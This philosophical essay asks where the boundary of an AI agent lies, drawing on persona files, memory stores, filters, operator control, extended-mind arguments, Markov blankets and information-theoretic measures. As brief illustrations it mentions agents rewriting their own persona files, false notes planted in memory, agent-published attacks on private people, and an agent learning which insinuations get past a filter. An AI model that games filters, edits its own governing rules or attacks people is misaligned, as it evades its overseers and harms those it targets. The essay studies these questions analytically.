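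OpenClaw's documentation makes this distinction in practical terms. It calls safety instructions in the prompt "advisory" and tells owners who want enforcement to use tool permissions, approval steps or a sandbox (a closed-off environment for running commands). OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* recommends the persona file for tone, opinions and rules of conduct, but warns against turning it into a "security policy dump". So a line about leaving private people alone looks like a restraint but acts as a constituting support, because nothing else stops the post if the model doesn't follow it.

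Enabling supports are easier to separate from identity. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) gives code interpreters, calendars and maps as examples of tools that a model can use. In *Agent Identity Evals*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) gave agents based on GPT-4o-mini a set of identity tests and then a planning task. The agents scored zero on reliably stating their assigned name and role, but those with tools still planned well. The tests were small, and Perrier and Bennett accept that a less strict scoring rule might have found some identity. Still, the results suggest that a system can do a lot with its tools while having very little stable identity.

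The same support can both restrain an agent and help constitute it. SemaClaw keeps each agent's persona and memory in a separate area, so agents running side by side share none of this material. This separation limits what each agent can read. It also helps constitute each agent, rather as a membrane does for a cell, because without it one agent's notes could end up in another's context and the two would be harder to tell apart.

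### Agents that edit their own persona file

An agent that is allowed to rewrite the file that constitutes it is a mixed case. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, a starting text for persona files, ends with the line "This file is yours to evolve" and includes an instruction to inform the user of any change. If the agent on the discussion site adds a sentence about apologising more readily, and the harness later loads the new version, the agent has helped to maintain and change its own identity.

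An OpenClaw agent that edits its own persona file maintains only part of its boundary. As Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains, the agent doesn't choose to read the file, because the harness has already put the text in the prompt. The operator controls the disk, the permission to write to it and the off switch. Operators can also install a small program that swaps in a different persona file during loading, in which case the agent's edit would stay on the disk and never reach the model. In terms of closure of constraints, the agent helps to produce one of the structures that channel its behaviour, but most of the others come from elsewhere.

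Operators can try to prevent such edits through instructions or file permissions. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) uses a persona file closely modelled on OpenClaw's, but with the last line changed to "Don't modify this file. Read only." The file still includes, a few words earlier, encouragement for the agent to update its files. Wilson and colleagues instead gave their agents no permission to write to the persona file, a restriction that, unlike an instruction, doesn't depend on the model's compliance. They hoped to avoid the kind of drift that Scott Shambaugh had described in the MJ Rathbun case.

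Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, offers a clearer way to describe who controls what. He distinguishes what a system can represent about its own workings, what it can change by its own operation, and what an outsider can inspect or change. In the example, these three differ.

The agent can represent its persona file, since the text is in its prompt, and can change it if it has write permission. The prompt may also describe the settings that govern approval for running commands, so the agent may be able to represent them, but OpenClaw's configuration tool does not let it change them. The operator can do both. The agent ordinarily has no description of the model's weights and cannot alter them while it runs, but the company that trained the model can read and retrain them.

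A system can also change itself without representing the change. When a long conversation fills the context window, OpenClaw replaces the older part with a summary. If the harness counts as part of the system, the system has changed what it will act on next without needing any description of the change. Koch calls such a modification blind. A modification is reflexive when the system's representation of what it is changing helps to cause the change, for example if the agent reads its old line on apologies, judges it too grudging and rewrites it.

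An agent's description of itself may also be inaccurate. Perrier and Bennett imagine an agent that claims never to store personal data while its memory module saves every conversation to disk. They also derive a limit on how far prompting can correct such mismatches. If an agent has drifted from its intended identity in four respects and prompts can change only one of them, prompting can undo at most a quarter of the drift, however many corrections the user types. This result follows almost directly from their assumptions, but it is a useful warning to anyone who hopes to repair an agent by prompting it.

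Whether an edit counts as self-modification depends on whether the system's boundary includes the persona file. Koch adds that drawing a wider boundary does not make the original, smaller system any more able to modify itself.

Koch also grades modifications by what they change. At the lowest grade, a system acts without altering how it works. At higher grades, it changes a local rule, then a rule that controls other rules or the mechanism for changing them, and finally the criterion by which it judges changes. An edit to the agent's tone would be local. Changing its procedure for revising its persona would go deeper, and replacing "keep edits that get more replies" with "keep edits that readers find fair" would change the criterion. Koch finds no uncontroversial case of criterion revision in current AI systems. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites the code it uses to improve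 itself, keeps selection criteria that outsiders set. An agent with an editable persona file is not a clear exception, because the model's trained dispositions, which the agent cannot edit, would still influence which new criterion it adopted.

If everything in the file can change, something other than its contents has to make the agent the same one afterwards. Koch leaves open what that could be. For many AI agents, in practice it may be the account name and the folder where the harness looks for the file, both of which the operator controls.

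### Which supports bear on whose behaviour it is

A persona file helps determine whose behaviour a post is, because it influences what the model writes and supplies the character to whom readers attribute the result. Writing the file does not by itself make every later post the operator's, just as a grown child's acts are her own even though other people helped shape her character. But a line such as the one about never letting a critic have the last word is a specific contribution to the attack that follows. If the harness drops the persona file, a post under the same name is poor evidence about the persona, although the operator may still have to answer for it.

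Restoring supports matter in a narrower way. They help determine whether today's agent is continuing something it began yesterday, and whether it is acting on a true record of what happened. The planted note about a mock feud, for example, was not a true record. Enabling supports, such as the hourly timer, usually matter least, but a search tool that returns a libel as fact matters more because it misinforms the agent as well as keeping it running.

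Restraints are different because they can be present without affecting what gets published. If the output filter passes Tuesday's draft unchanged, the post is what the model would have written without the filter, so it is no less the agent's. When the filter blocks a draft, as in one version of Monday's story, it does explain what readers see. A persona file usually affects what gets published because, when the harness loads it properly, it helps produce every draft, including those no filter would have changed.

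This contrast weakens if the agent learns what the filter blocks. Suppose the harness reports each refusal to the agent, which saves a note that insults are blocked but insinuations get through. The agent's next post passes the filter unchanged, but the filter has still helped shape it. Whether restraint also reduces blame is a separate question, since a post can be entirely the agent's own work even though someone else could have stopped it.

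## Whether there is one right place to draw the boundary

Whether the persona file is an outside support or part of the agent depends on where the boundary goes. If only one boundary is correct, only one of these descriptions can be right. But if observers may draw the boundary as they like, they can draw it to blame either the operator or the agent, whichever they prefer.

### Four prior choices

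In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that we can say whether a system is an agent only after making several choices, which they collectively call a reference frame. They split Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of agency into four conditions and argue that each requires a choice.

The first choice is where to draw the boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick can count as part of the person or as an object in the surroundings.

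The second choice is what to count as the source of an action. A bird is the source of its wingbeats, but a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over is not the source of its fall. To make this distinction precise, an observer needs a causal model, which lists variables and the influences between them. Two observers using different but reasonable models can disagree about whether the system contains an agent.

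Goals are even harder to attribute, because any behaviour fits some goal. One can say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20°C wants the room at 20°C. Researchers face a formal version of this problem when they try to infer a program's rewards from its behaviour. If the reward is zero for everything, no action is worse than any other, so whatever the program does is consistent with that reward. Ruling out such goals requires a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.

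The last choice is what counts as adapting. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room cools. It adapts if any change in output counts, but not if adapting requires a change in the rule that connects temperature to output.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and say they offer neither a rigorous definition of a frame nor a formal proof. They conclude that every measurement of agency depends on a frame, but their supporting claims are only that two plausible sets of variables sometimes lead to different verdicts, and that many systems are adaptive on one frame and not on another. They could reply that a verdict presupposes a frame even when all reasonable frames lead to the same verdict. That may be true, but in those cases the dependence makes no practical difference.

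### One machine, two best strategies

Abel and colleagues base their claim about boundaries partly on Jiang's *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019). A program that learns to play video games often shrinks the screen image before processing it. One can treat the shrinking as part of the game or as the first step in the program's perception. The program runs identically either way, but Jiang shows that the optimal policy, the rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward on average, can differ.

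In a simplified version of one of his examples, a machine enters one of two rooms. Each room contains a coin under a camera. The coin in the first room shows heads nine times in ten, and the coin in the second shows heads half the time. The machine calls heads or tails and wins £1 if it is right, but its camera is so blurred that the two sides look the same.

Suppose first that the camera belongs to the surroundings. The agent then receives only a blur, and its best policy is to enter the first room and call heads, which wins 90p on average. Now suppose that the camera belongs to the agent. Its surroundings then contain a coin that plainly shows one side or the other, and the best policy is to call that side. This wins £1 every time, so the choice of room no longer matters. The machine can't follow that policy with the camera it has, but in the standard theory the surroundings and the rewards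 determine which policy is optimal, whatever the machine's equipment can manage. (One consequence is that a learner with the blurred camera may gain nothing by copying an expert with a clear one, who has no reason to prefer the first room.)

If the machine always enters the second room and calls heads, it wins 50p on average wherever we draw the boundary. Jiang points out that the average return from any fixed policy doesn't depend on the boundary. So the boundary affects what the machine should have done, but not what it did or what resulted.

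This makes his result more relevant to blame than to causation. For example, the agent's search on Tuesday missed the rule against naming employers. If the memory store is inside the boundary, the agent had the rule and could have done better. If the store is outside, the model may have done as well as it could with the text it received. Either way, the failed search helps explain the post.

### Changing what an action leads to

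*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experimental test for agency. The paper defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

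Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only three times in four. If it heads right, its chance of finding the cheese is

(0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.70

and if it heads left, its chance is 0.30. Now the experimenters put the cheese on the left nine times in ten and let the mouse learn this over repeated trials. A mouse that wants cheese will start heading left. If the experimenters instead left the cheese alone but made the ice so bad that the mouse usually slid the wrong way, it would also start heading left.

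The experimenters then make the mouse's final position independent of the direction it chooses, so moving the cheese no longer gives it a reason to change direction. On this test, a part of a system makes decisions if its rule of behaviour responds to changes in the consequences of the behaviour, and stops responding when the behaviour has no consequences.

Whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on where the boundary is drawn. If someone replaces a room's heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They say much the same about programs trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process adapts to new consequences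 but the finished program generally does not.

To apply the test to the agent on the discussion site, suppose that attacks have been winning it followers, and that the platform begins suspending accounts for them. Take the operator as outside the boundary first, and forbid any edits for a week. If no news of the new policy reaches the agent, it will probably carry on as before, like the thermostat. If a notice about suspensions reaches its prompt and it stops publishing attacks for that reason, it has adapted, although nobody has retrained the model. (Kenton and colleagues' remark about finished programs fits language models less well, because people can tell such a model about new consequences in words, as they can tell a person.)

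Suppose the boundary now includes the operator, and edits are allowed again. The platform suspends the account, the operator adds a line against attacks to the persona file, and the attacks stop. The larger system has adapted, even if the model would never have changed course by itself. These results are compatible because they concern different systems. Comparing them also helps with attribution, because if the attacks stop only when the operator edits the file, the operator is the part of the system that responds to consequences.

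Somebody still has to choose the variables for the test. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, in a line that Abel and colleagues quote, that finding an agent is "relative to a frame" in this sense. Ryan Carey, commenting on zac_kenton's 2022 forum post *Discovering Agents*, noted that the test works well when the variables are already neatly divided into events, such as the mouse's position, and the mechanisms that govern them. A persona file is hard to place in either group. It looks like an event because the model receives it as text, but it also helps set the rule by which the agent responds to every request.

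### Otto's notebook

The best-known argument for counting supports as part of a system comes from the philosophy of mind. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he carries everywhere before setting off. Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga, which would mean that part of his mind is outside his head.

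Clark and Chalmers did not claim that every useful object is part of the mind. Otto always has his notebook with him, consults it easily and trusts what is written in it. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it, though they were less sure that this was necessary. By these standards, there is a fairly good case for counting the persona file as part of the agent, because the harness supplies it at every session and the model usually follows it. The case for the memory store is weaker, because its search can miss a rule and outsiders can plant false notes in it. There is almost no case for the output filter, since the agent never consults it.

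Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa objected that one thing can be coupled to another without being part of it. A violinist adjusts her playing to a hall's echo, and the echo depends on her playing, but the hall is not part of the violinist. They also argued that words in a notebook have meaning only because people have conventions for reading them, whereas thoughts need none. Human memory also has features that notebooks lack, such as better recall of the first and last items in a list.

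Defenders of the extended mind reply that their argument rested on the notebook's role in guiding what Otto does, not on coupling alone. They think Inga's memory plays the same role for her. Neither the notebook on its own nor any single brain cell has beliefs about the museum. This reply answers the charge of a simple confusion, but it leaves open how alike the two roles have to be. The notebook and Inga's memory both store an address and make it available when needed. When they are described in more detail, they differ in all the ways that Adams and Aizawa list, and the case for including the notebook becomes weaker.

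Experiments can show that something outside the brain affects thinking without showing whether it is part of the mind. Clark, in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, describes a study by Havas and colleagues in which Botox stiffened people's faces and slowed their reading of emotional sentences, such as one saying that their closest friend was in hospital. Moving one's face apparently helps in reading about emotions, but one could accept this and still regard the movement as an aid to thinking rather than a part of it.

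Clark was replying to Jakob Hohwy, who holds that the mind has one boundary, running from the sensory receptors to the point where commands leave for the muscles. Clark agrees that organisms have boundaries, but thinks they have several, that these can move, and that which one a theorist stresses depends on what the theorist wants to explain. Abel and colleagues hold a similar view but often call the choice arbitrary, even though a choice that serves an explanation can be a bad one if the explanation fails.

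Kim Sterelny took a position between Clark and his critics. In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Figà-Talamanca summarises Sterelny's view that people build material and social structures that make thinking easier or make new kinds of thinking possible. For Sterelny, cases like Otto's are an unusual extreme, and most such structures support a mind without being part of it. This seems right for most of an AI agent's tools. A search engine shared by thousands of agents makes each of them more capable, but calling it part of any one agent would add little. The persona file is closer to Otto's notebook, and Sterelny's view does not settle whether it is part of the agent.

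### The octopus and its arm

Figà-Talamanca also argues that existing AI systems should not count as agents by themselves. He is responding to an influential 2004 account by Floridi and Sanders, who consider an artificial system an agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptive. They call a system autonomous if it can act on its own initiative, not only in reaction to events.

Figà-Talamanca points out that an octopus arm meets all three conditions. About three-fifths of the animal's nervous system is in its arms, and a severed arm keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. When an octopus fetches food, the arm's own nerves determine where it bends. But an observer can call this movement fetching only because the food goes to the mouth. If a severed arm bent in the same way, it might be inspecting the food or just twitching. Figà-Talamanca concludes that the arm lacks what he calls functional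 unity, the capacity both to generate goals and to pursue them, which only the whole octopus has. He thinks AI systems are like the arm. For example, the software in a self-driving car is driving only in relation to somebody who has decided where to go.

He considers the objection that a sailor's work also makes full sense only as part of sailing the ship. He replies that an observer watching one sailor alone can still see that the sailor is acting on purpose, whereas a compass does nothing purposeful without a user.

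The argument relies on two standards, which give different results for the agent on the discussion site. The first is whether an observer can interpret the behaviour in isolation. The agent meets this fairly well, because a reader who knows nothing about the operator can understand Monday's statement that it does not attack private people. The second is whether the system generates its own goals. Here the argument is stronger, because the agent's instructions come from a file and from users. But training may also have given the agent tendencies that came from neither the operator nor the users. Figà-Talamanca would count these as the programmers' goals, though an opponent could say that people also get many of their goals from upbringing and training.

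Even if Figà-Talamanca is right about agency, we can still trace the cause of a behaviour to one part of a system. The octopus fetches the food, and the arm's nerves explain why the arm bends where it does. Similarly, the wording of Tuesday's attack might be due to the model, even if only a larger system including the operator was an agent.

### Which part of an AI system

With AI agents there are more options than including or excluding the operator. *This Is So Claude!* surveys what philosophers have proposed as the thing a user is talking to. It stresses that someone can know which technical processes produced a reply without knowing which entity, if any, was speaking. The proposals have different implications for Tuesday's post:

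| Candidate | What it is | What follows for Tuesday's post |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained weights, which many customers share | The post bears on every agent that uses the model |
| Running instance | One continuous run of the model | If Monday's run has ended, Monday's refusal belongs to something else |
| Conversation | A transcript with its settings and memory, perhaps involving several models | Monday and Tuesday can be parts of one thing if the harness carries the record across |
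| Persona | A recognisable character | The post is the persona's only if that character was active, and other copies may share the credit or blame |
| Supported system | The model with its files, tools and perhaps its filter | A filter inside the boundary that blocks a draft is the system restraining itself |

The persona option has at least two versions. *This Is So Claude!* describes work by Beckmann and Butlin, who discuss evidence that personas correspond to regions of a model's internal activity. On one version, a candidate mind is a stretch of a single conversation during which the activity stays within one region. On the other, it consists of all the stretches within that region, across all conversations with the same model. If an agent lost its persona file partway through an exchange and began answering as the model's default character, the first version would treat this as the end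 of one candidate and the start of another. The second would group the new stretch with the default character's appearances in other people's conversations. Both versions need the regions to be fairly distinct and stable, and Beckmann and Butlin regard the evidence for this as preliminary.

Asking the model is unlikely to settle the matter. Douglas and colleagues, who drew up the list of six meanings of "an AI self", tested whether models could adopt each one and whether doing so changed their behaviour. *This Is So Claude!* points out that a boundary is not the true one just because a model can adopt it. An actor can play several roles without being any of those characters.

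The right boundary depends on the decision being made. Another customer who wants to know whether its own agents might publish attacks should ask about the model. A reader deciding whether to block the account needs to know about the supported system, including whether its filter works.

### Many possible boundaries, but not any boundary

A system can have several acceptable boundaries without every boundary being acceptable. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a reinforcement learning program with two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic estimates how much reward each action would bring, and the actor chooses the action the critic rates highest. The researchers accept a detailed description with two agents, an actor that seeks high ratings and a critic that seeks accurate ones, as well as a coarser description with one agent that seeks reward. But they reject a third reasonable-looking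 description, in which the critic is an agent and the actor is not, because it implies that the program is not trying to influence its surroundings, when in practice it is.

An observer who uses closure of constraints must also choose a time period, but after that, which parts of a cell help produce one another is a fact about the cell.

Some boundaries are mathematically valid but useless for a given purpose. Jiang discusses an extreme case in which the environment contains the outcome of every future random event from the start. Every learning problem can be described this way. But the best policy under that description requires knowing all those outcomes in advance, and it would be absurd to blame a real machine for doing worse.

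One possible rule is to choose the boundary that best predicts behaviour. Abel and colleagues suggest that the philosopher Daniel Dennett's approach, which treats a system as an agent when doing so is useful, might be developed into a rule about predictive or explanatory power, but they leave comparing such rules to later work. A predictive rule gives good reason to include the persona file, which strongly affected the length of posts in Wilson and colleagues' experiment. But adding information about the operator, the users and the platform can often improve a prediction too, so the rule tends to enlarge the boundary without limit unless it also favours smaller boundaries. It can also pick out something that predicts restraint without causing it, as the length of a persona file would if careful operators happened to write longer ones.

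Another rule is stability under intervention, which means checking whether a claim about the system stays true when something outside the proposed boundary changes. If the hosting company moves the model to another data centre and the agent writes the same sort of posts, the data centre can stay outside. If a new persona file changes the posts, a claim about the agent's character that leaves out the file is unreliable. This rule suits attribution better because it is based on causes. However, a different request from a user also changes the posts, and nobody thinks the user is part of the agent. The coupling objection therefore applies here too, because something can affect a system without being part of it.

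When drawing the boundary, it helps to ask which occasions the claim is meant to cover. The agent has the same persona file with every user, but the requests vary. For a claim about how this agent generally treats strangers, the boundary should therefore include the file, and the requests should count as circumstances. If the claim is about how this operator's agents behave, the operator belongs inside the boundary, because the next agent may have a different file.

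In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle doubt that agency is a property of individual systems. They think people attribute it to one another and to machines in particular social settings, and that a machine's status can vary with the observer. They also warn that companies may gain from persuading the public that models are agents, because blame can then shift from the company to the software. This useful warning is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of their view. If agency were only a matter of attribution, a company that convinced everyone its model had acted alone would not have misled anyone about the agency involved. Timaite and Castelle could still object that the attribution lets the company escape accountability. That is a good objection to the practice, but it does not show that the attribution is false.

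The boundary is most open to abuse when someone moves it after seeing the outcome. If an operator counts the filter as part of the agent when it blocks an abusive draft, and claims credit for the agent's restraint, they should not treat the persona file as someone else's text when it encourages an attack.

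## Testing whether a boundary is kept from inside or outside

Once an observer has settled on a boundary, what keeps it in place is a factual question. Suppose the boundary of the agent on the discussion site includes its persona file, and the file has been the same every morning for a month. Perhaps nobody has changed it, or perhaps users have been tampering with it and either the operator or the agent has been restoring it overnight. Someone who only reads the file each morning can't tell which of these happened.

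### Markov blankets

The best-known mathematical tool for describing boundaries is the Markov blanket, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on probability. A blanket is a set of variables that screens one part of a system from the rest. Someone who knows the values of those variables can learn nothing more about the inside from facts about the outside, or the reverse. During a single call to a language model, the input and output text are close to being a blanket. The operator's mood may have affected the prompt, but someone who has both texts would learn nothing more about the model's calculations from knowing the mood.

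In the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, living things persist by keeping down a quantity that roughly measures how surprising their sensations are, and a Markov blanket marks the boundary between an organism and its surroundings. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2021), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, object that this confuses two kinds of blanket. A "Pearl blanket" is a feature of a model that shows which variables the modeller can ignore, while a "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a physical boundary in the world. Inferring the second from the first requires philosophical premises that the success of the mathematics does not supply. The objection seems right, since in many weather models today's conditions screen off yesterday's from tomorrow's without forming a physical boundary.

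Bruineberg and colleagues' paper drew dozens of replies. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept that the distinction is useful but see a continuum between the two readings. Another reply, *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* (2022), holds that stable blankets are not a feature of organisms, because living systems continually destroy and rebuild their boundaries. That may go too far, since a statistical pattern can stay the same while the molecules behind it change, but the reply does identify the rebuilding as something a blanket leaves out.

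*«Boundaries», Part 3a*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, defines a living system as a part of the world with an interior, which he calls the viscera, and a boundary that approximately separates the viscera from everything else. The boundary has a passive part, which carries influence inward, and an active part, which carries it outward. Critch measures leaks in each direction. "Infiltration" is how much information the surroundings give about the next state of the viscera and the active boundary, beyond what the present state of the viscera and the whole boundary already gives. If an AI agent's memory store belongs to the viscera and its prompt to the passive boundary, planting a false note directly in the store counts as infiltration, but arguing with the agent in a message does not.

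Critch's last condition is that the viscera and boundary together make decisions that keep all these properties going. The formal version is weaker than this wording, since it requires only that some decision rule based on the viscera and boundary keeps describing the system accurately over a period. If one does, infiltration stayed low and the system's choices did not wreck the boundary. But a sealed vacuum flask could do well on this test with the rule "stay as you are". Critch adds a matching condition on the environment, which must be hospitable enough for the system to survive. When both conditions hold, the boundary has lasted, but they do not measure how much each side contributed to maintaining it. A flask's glass and a cell's membrane might screen off their contents equally well, although only the cell makes its own wall, so a Markov blanket can locate a boundary without showing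 what maintains it.

### A boundary that moves

For a time it seemed that blankets could not do even that much for an agent that moves. In *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, Demski (2023) gives an argument that he credits to Sam Eisenstat. It treats the world as a grid, with a variable for each place at each time, and a blanket as a fixed set of these variables. One can draw a blanket round a rock, or round a robot that always rolls east at the same speed. But if the robot turns left at a red light and right at a green one, a set wide enough for both routes includes a lot of empty street, and a set that covers only one route misses the robot when it takes the other.

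Waiting to see which way the robot turns does not help identify its blanket, because a blanket depends on the probabilities before the values are known. Once all the values are known, one variable can provide no further information about another, so any set of variables would count as a blanket. One could define a variable that follows the robot everywhere, but that requires having already identified the robot.

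Demski later withdrew the argument after a commenter pointed out that the blanket can be any quantity computable from the full state of the world, not just a set of places. One example is the temperature of the robot's surface, wherever that surface is. Demski conceded that he had assumed, unnecessarily, that the blanket must fit neatly into a causal model. He still thought that dropping the assumption created a problem, because Critch needs a boundary with inputs and outputs, and it is hard to say what causes what among quantities that have no clear place in a causal model. The commenter agreed that the simplest set-up lacks some account of where the agent is.

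This is less of a problem in practice for AI agents. A hosting company may run an agent's model in a different data centre every hour, but "the text now in the agent's prompt" still refers to something definite. An experimenter can also change that text and see what follows, which recovers the causal information Demski worried about losing.

### Measuring individuality

In *The information theory of individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) ask how visitors to another planet could pick out its individuals while knowing almost nothing beforehand about life there. They suggest looking for collections of things that carry information about themselves from the past into the future. An ant colony might qualify, even though the ants are physically separate and most never reproduce.

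Their measures use mutual information. I(X; Y) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y, where a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. I(X; Y | Z) is the reduction for somebody who already knows Z. S is the state of the proposed individual, and E is the state of its environment.

| Type of individual | Measure | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Organismal | A* = I(S now; S next) | An animal well adapted to its surroundings |
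| Colonial | A = I(S now; S next \| E now) | Microbes that regulate themselves through constant exchange with their surroundings |
| Driven, or environmentally determined | nC = I(E now; S next \| S now) | A vortex that a temperature difference produces in a fluid |

The organismal and colonial measures, A* and A, differ in how they treat information that the system and its environment share. If either one would be enough to predict the system's next state, A* attributes the information to the system and A attributes it to the environment. A also includes information available only from the two together. Suppose a lamp has a button that switches it on if it is off and off if it is on, and that at each step someone presses the button with probability one half. The lamp's present state alone doesn't help predict its next one, so A* is 0. If we know whether the button is being pressed, the present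 state determines the next one, so A is 1 bit. The driven measure is also 1 bit, because if we know the lamp's present state, whether the button is pressed determines the next one. A system can score on more than one measure, and each is a matter of degree.

Krakauer and colleagues call a system informationally closed when nC is zero. This differs from closure of constraints, which concerns what produces what. They warn that informational closure "does not require causal independence". The environment may be controlling the system, as long as an observer can already predict the result from the system's present state.

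The measures do not determine a system's boundary, because adding variables to the system never lowers A* or A. A search for the highest score would therefore end with the whole world as one individual unless it also penalised size. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, which applies the theory to model ecosystems, uses a stricter requirement. A group of species counts as an individual if it predicts its own future better than any part of it does, and if adding anything more makes the prediction worse.

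### Two files that always agree

A constructed example shows what these measures can miss. Let S be 1 if the agent's persona file contains the line about leaving private people alone, and 0 otherwise. Let E be the same for a copy of the file on the operator's disk. A fair coin flip at the start determines whether both files have the line or neither does.

In case 1, a program overwrites the operator's copy (E) with the persona file (S) every night and leaves the persona file alone, so S copies itself and E copies S. In case 2, the program instead overwrites the persona file with the operator's copy, so E copies itself and S copies E.

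Tomorrow's S equals today's S in both cases, so knowing today's S removes the whole bit of uncertainty and A* is 1 bit. Today's E has the same value as today's S. Learning S therefore adds nothing once we know E, so A is 0, and learning E adds nothing once we know S, so nC is 0. By these measures, the persona file looks organismal in both cases, even though in case 2 the operator's copy determines its contents every night. Watching for longer would not distinguish the cases, because the two files always match.

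That perfect agreement causes the problem. If two separate coin flips had set the files at the start, the measures for the first night would be 1, 1 and 0 in case 1, and 0, 0 and 1 in case 2, which is correct. Accidental errors in a long record can also give the right answer, since each one shows which file follows the other, but a well-run support leaves few of them to observe.

Krakauer and colleagues' own simulation contains a similar pattern. They take two binary units, a system and an environment, and vary how strongly each influences the system's next state. When the environment has a memory and the system follows it closely, A* is high while A and nC are low. They interpret this as the system adapting to its environment and internalising the information. Sometimes that will be true, but case 2 gives the same pattern even though the persona file has internalised nothing. They also say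 that an individual needs some way of correcting errors, which separates living things from many merely physical ones, but none of the three measures tests for this. An earlier version, *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014), acknowledges that using information theory "forfeits mechanism".

### Disturb, then cut

Suppose both files contain the line, and someone deletes it from the persona file at noon. In case 1, the line stays deleted, and that night it is also removed from the operator's copy. In case 2, the line is back in the persona file by morning.

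The file that recovers does so because an outside program restores it, so its recovery is not a sign that it maintains itself. The file in case 1 stays as it is without help but, like a scratched stone, does not repair itself.

Case 3 has real internal repair. The agent keeps three copies of its persona file, all inside the boundary, and every night each copy takes the majority value of the three. The operator's copy takes it too. If all three start the same, the measures are again 1, 0 and 0. If someone deletes the line from one copy, the values become 0, 1 and 1. The majority is still 1, so by morning all three are 1 again, without using the operator's copy.

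Disturbing the system therefore distinguishes case 1 from the others but cannot distinguish case 2 from case 3. To tell those two apart, one has to repeat the disturbance with the support cut off. Nothing then passes from the operator's disk to the agent, and each file keeps its contents until something inside the boundary changes them.

| | Delete the line, support connected | Delete the line, support cut off |
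|---|---|---|
| Case 1: S copies itself | The deletion lasts | The deletion lasts |
| Case 2: S copies E | The line returns | The deletion lasts |
| Case 3: majority of three internal copies | The line returns | The line returns |

If the system recovers from the damage both with the support connected and with it cut, it can repair this damage without that support. If it recovers only with the support connected, it needs the support. If it never recovers, the feature has lasted without anything maintaining it. Cutting the support without disturbing anything would not have distinguished these three systems, because all of them would have carried on as before.

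The result applies only to the disturbance tested. If someone deletes the line from two of the three copies in case 3, the majority rule removes it from the third as well. The result also depends on where the observer draws the boundary. If the boundary encloses only one copy, the other two are an outside support, and case 3 looks like case 2.

A system that recovers in both runs may still have relied on the outside support in the first, because the support might do the same work as the system's own repairs, but faster. The second run shows only that the system could have recovered alone. Comparing how quickly and completely it recovers in each run gives some idea of whether the system or the support made the repairs in the first, as does disabling the internal repair and seeing whether the support is enough by itself.

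Fraile Navarro's experiment on Paul, the agent that lost its persona text, comes close to this test. Removing the text both disturbed the persona and cut off its outside support, since the harness no longer put the text back. The persona almost never returned until the text did, so the harness was almost entirely responsible for maintaining it.

### Slow supports, backups and tests that destroy the system

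A test has to run for longer than the slowest support takes to act. Suppose the program in case 2 runs once a month instead of every night. An experimenter who deletes the line and watches for a week will see that it stays deleted and conclude that nothing restores it. The test also has to outlast any reserves. If the OpenLife researchers had stopped all payments on the first day, their agents would have kept going on their starting balance, and a short test would have made the agents look self-supporting.

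Waiting longer creates a different problem, because every organism eventually fails if it is cut off from enough things. A bacterium without sugar stops repairing its membrane, even though the bacterium was doing the repairs. So the experimenter should cut off outside repair work but keep ordinary supplies flowing as far as possible. A dialysis patient who has food and water but no machine cannot clear the waste from his blood, but a cut on his hand still heals. The test can therefore give different answers for different functions, and there may be no single answer for the patient as a whole.

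A backup is the easiest support to overlook, since it does nothing until something goes wrong. It may also have a backup of its own. If the operator's disk is offline and a second copy on another server restores the persona file, the experimenter has cut one support and learned only that the agent can do without that one. (Some backups give no protection at all. In case 1 the operator's copy takes on the damage the same night, and is useful only if the operator keeps older versions.)

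Some systems arrange their own outside support. Critch distinguishes crossing a boundary from violating it. When two single-celled paramecia exchange DNA, each opens up according to its own decision rules, so the exchange violates neither boundary. A patient who books his own dialysis sessions is in a similar position. Disconnecting the machine shows that he depends on it, but only the run with the machine connected shows that he arranges its use. Who initiated a repair is therefore worth recording, as well as who carried it out. An agent that notices a missing line and asks the operator to restore it contributes more to the repair than one whose operator finds the gap.

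The test can also destroy what it is meant to examine. If the disturbance wrecks the repair machinery, failure to recover shows only that the disturbance was too strong. The second step can kill a person, so doctors make small, reversible reductions in support. To find out whether a patient can come off a ventilator, for example, they reduce the machine's help for a short trial, watch the patient's breathing, and restore the help if the patient tires.

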